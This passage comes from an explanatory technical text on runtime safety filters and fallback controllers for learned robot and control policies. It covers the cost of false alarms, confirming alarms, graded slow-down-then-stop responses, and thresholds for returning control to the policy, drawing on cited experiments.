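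The fallback could also be slow. They note that extremum seeking can take a long time to converge with 22 magnets and may settle on a poor solution. To speed it up, they start from the policy's recommended settings, but these could be a bad starting point in unfamiliar conditions. An early alarm would not be enough if the beam hits the wall during the search.

### What needless switches cost

The most direct drawback of stopping after an alarm is lost work. When the box started near the table's edge, PEDM raised alarms in about 46 of the 88 episodes without a critical drop. Only 11 of the 100 episodes in this setting failed, so at least 35 of the 46 alarms came in successful episodes. If the arm stayed stopped after an alarm, the operator would lose at least 35 deliveries to prevent 9 drops. Stopping may be worthwhile when the arm carries glassware but not when it carries cardboard boxes.

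How much a false alarm disrupts the task also depends on the fallback. With the corrections by Ahmed and Begum, a false alarm only changes an action slightly. They report false alarms on 1.58% of steps, or about one step in a typical run of 80. With the controller by Sinha and colleagues, a single false alarm ends the task, because the controller cannot return to normal control.

When a person has to respond to alarms, false ones take up their attention. Suppose one operator supervises 20 robots, each robot makes 100 runs a day, and 5% of runs trigger a false alarm. The operator gets 100 false alarms a day, and if failures are rare, nearly all alarms are false. People tend to respond more slowly to alarms that are usually false, so switching to the fallback takes longer when an alarm is real. None of the experiments above measured this slowdown.

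Switching to the fallback can itself cause harm. The drone came down on the road because of its fallback. Braking is safe for a taxiing aircraft only if no other aircraft needs the runway, and the simulation measured only whether the aircraft stayed on the runway. If a robot arm freezes while pouring hot water, the water keeps pouring. Haider and colleagues tested their fallback only in episodes that already contained a critical drop, so they could not tell whether stopping the arm would have caused drops in other episodes.

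Raising the threshold reduces needless switches, but it can also make the filter miss many more unsafe states. In the driving simulation by Seo and colleagues, the filter with the calibrated threshold correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With a higher threshold, it correctly classified 98% of safe states but only 43% of unsafe ones.

### Confirming an alarm

Waiting for more evidence prevents momentary false alarms but delays the switch. Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested this approach on a policy that plays a version of Breakout. Their novelty score was an imitation error like that of Römer and colleagues, computed from the policy's own image features. Because single readings were noisy, they estimated the episode's average score with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate as each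 reading arrives. The system would switch if fewer than 0.5% of normal episodes would have an average that far from the usual one.

In Selby and Staley's example with a slightly lighter background, the estimate reached this level after about 50 steps. At ten steps a second, that would take five seconds, and the arm in the earlier example would travel 2.5 metres in that time. Selby and Staley did not run a fallback, and a 50-step delay does no damage in a video game.

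Each confirming frame costs the arm 5 centimetres and may remove few false alarms, since high scores tend to persist.

### Graded responses

A graded response starts mild and becomes stricter as evidence grows. Suppose the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second after the first high score and stops only after the third. The table compares this with stopping at once and with waiting, for the same computing time and brakes as before.

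| Response | Distance before the arm stops |
|---|---|
| Stop after one high score | 0.16 m |
| Slow down after one, stop after three | 0.18 m |
| Stop after three | 0.26 m |
| Stop after five | 0.36 m |

Slowing down while waiting to confirm an alarm recovers most of the distance lost by waiting, and a single false reading causes only a moment of slower movement. This works only if slowing down is itself safe, which it usually is for a robot arm but not for an aeroplane close to its minimum flying speed.

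Seo and colleagues describe a response with three levels. The robot follows the task policy if its action looks safe. If not, it follows the fallback policy, as long as the networks' predictions of what the fallback's action will do are similar enough. If they aren't, the robot halts and asks for help. In a demonstration with the block-stacking game Jenga, the filter kept working when the target block had an unfamiliar colour. It halted the robot when the camera images differed greatly from the training data.

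The extra level matters because a learned fallback can fail in unfamiliar conditions for the same reasons the policy does. It adds little delay, since the world model and its uncertainty take less than 0.1 seconds to compute. But halting can itself be unsafe. For example, a robot that stops with a block half out of a leaning tower may bring the tower down.

A person is usually too slow to be the first level of fallback. If an operator takes two seconds to respond, the arm travels another metre in that time. It is safer for the robot to slow down or stop automatically and for the operator to then decide what happens next.

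### Returning control to the policy

Returning control to the policy quickly limits the harm from a false alarm. The systems by Ahmed and Begum and by Seo and colleagues check every action, so the policy regains control as soon as it proposes a safe one. However, a quick return can also make the system switch back and forth. In the accelerator design, the same threshold triggers the switch to the fallback and the switch back, so a score that fluctuates around it would repeatedly transfer control between the two.

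One remedy is to set a lower threshold for returning to the policy than for switching away from it. Another is to require several normal scores in a row before the policy resumes. Both keep the robot in the fallback for longer, which leaves less time for its task.

Returning to the policy too early can do more harm than waiting too long. If the danger is still there, the detector has to detect it again, and the whole time budget restarts. The arm would move up to another 0.26 metres before it stopped, starting closer to the obstacle. Once the arm has stopped somewhere safe, waiting three extra frames adds only 0.3 seconds. A long confirmation period is therefore usually less harmful before the return to the policy than before the alarm.
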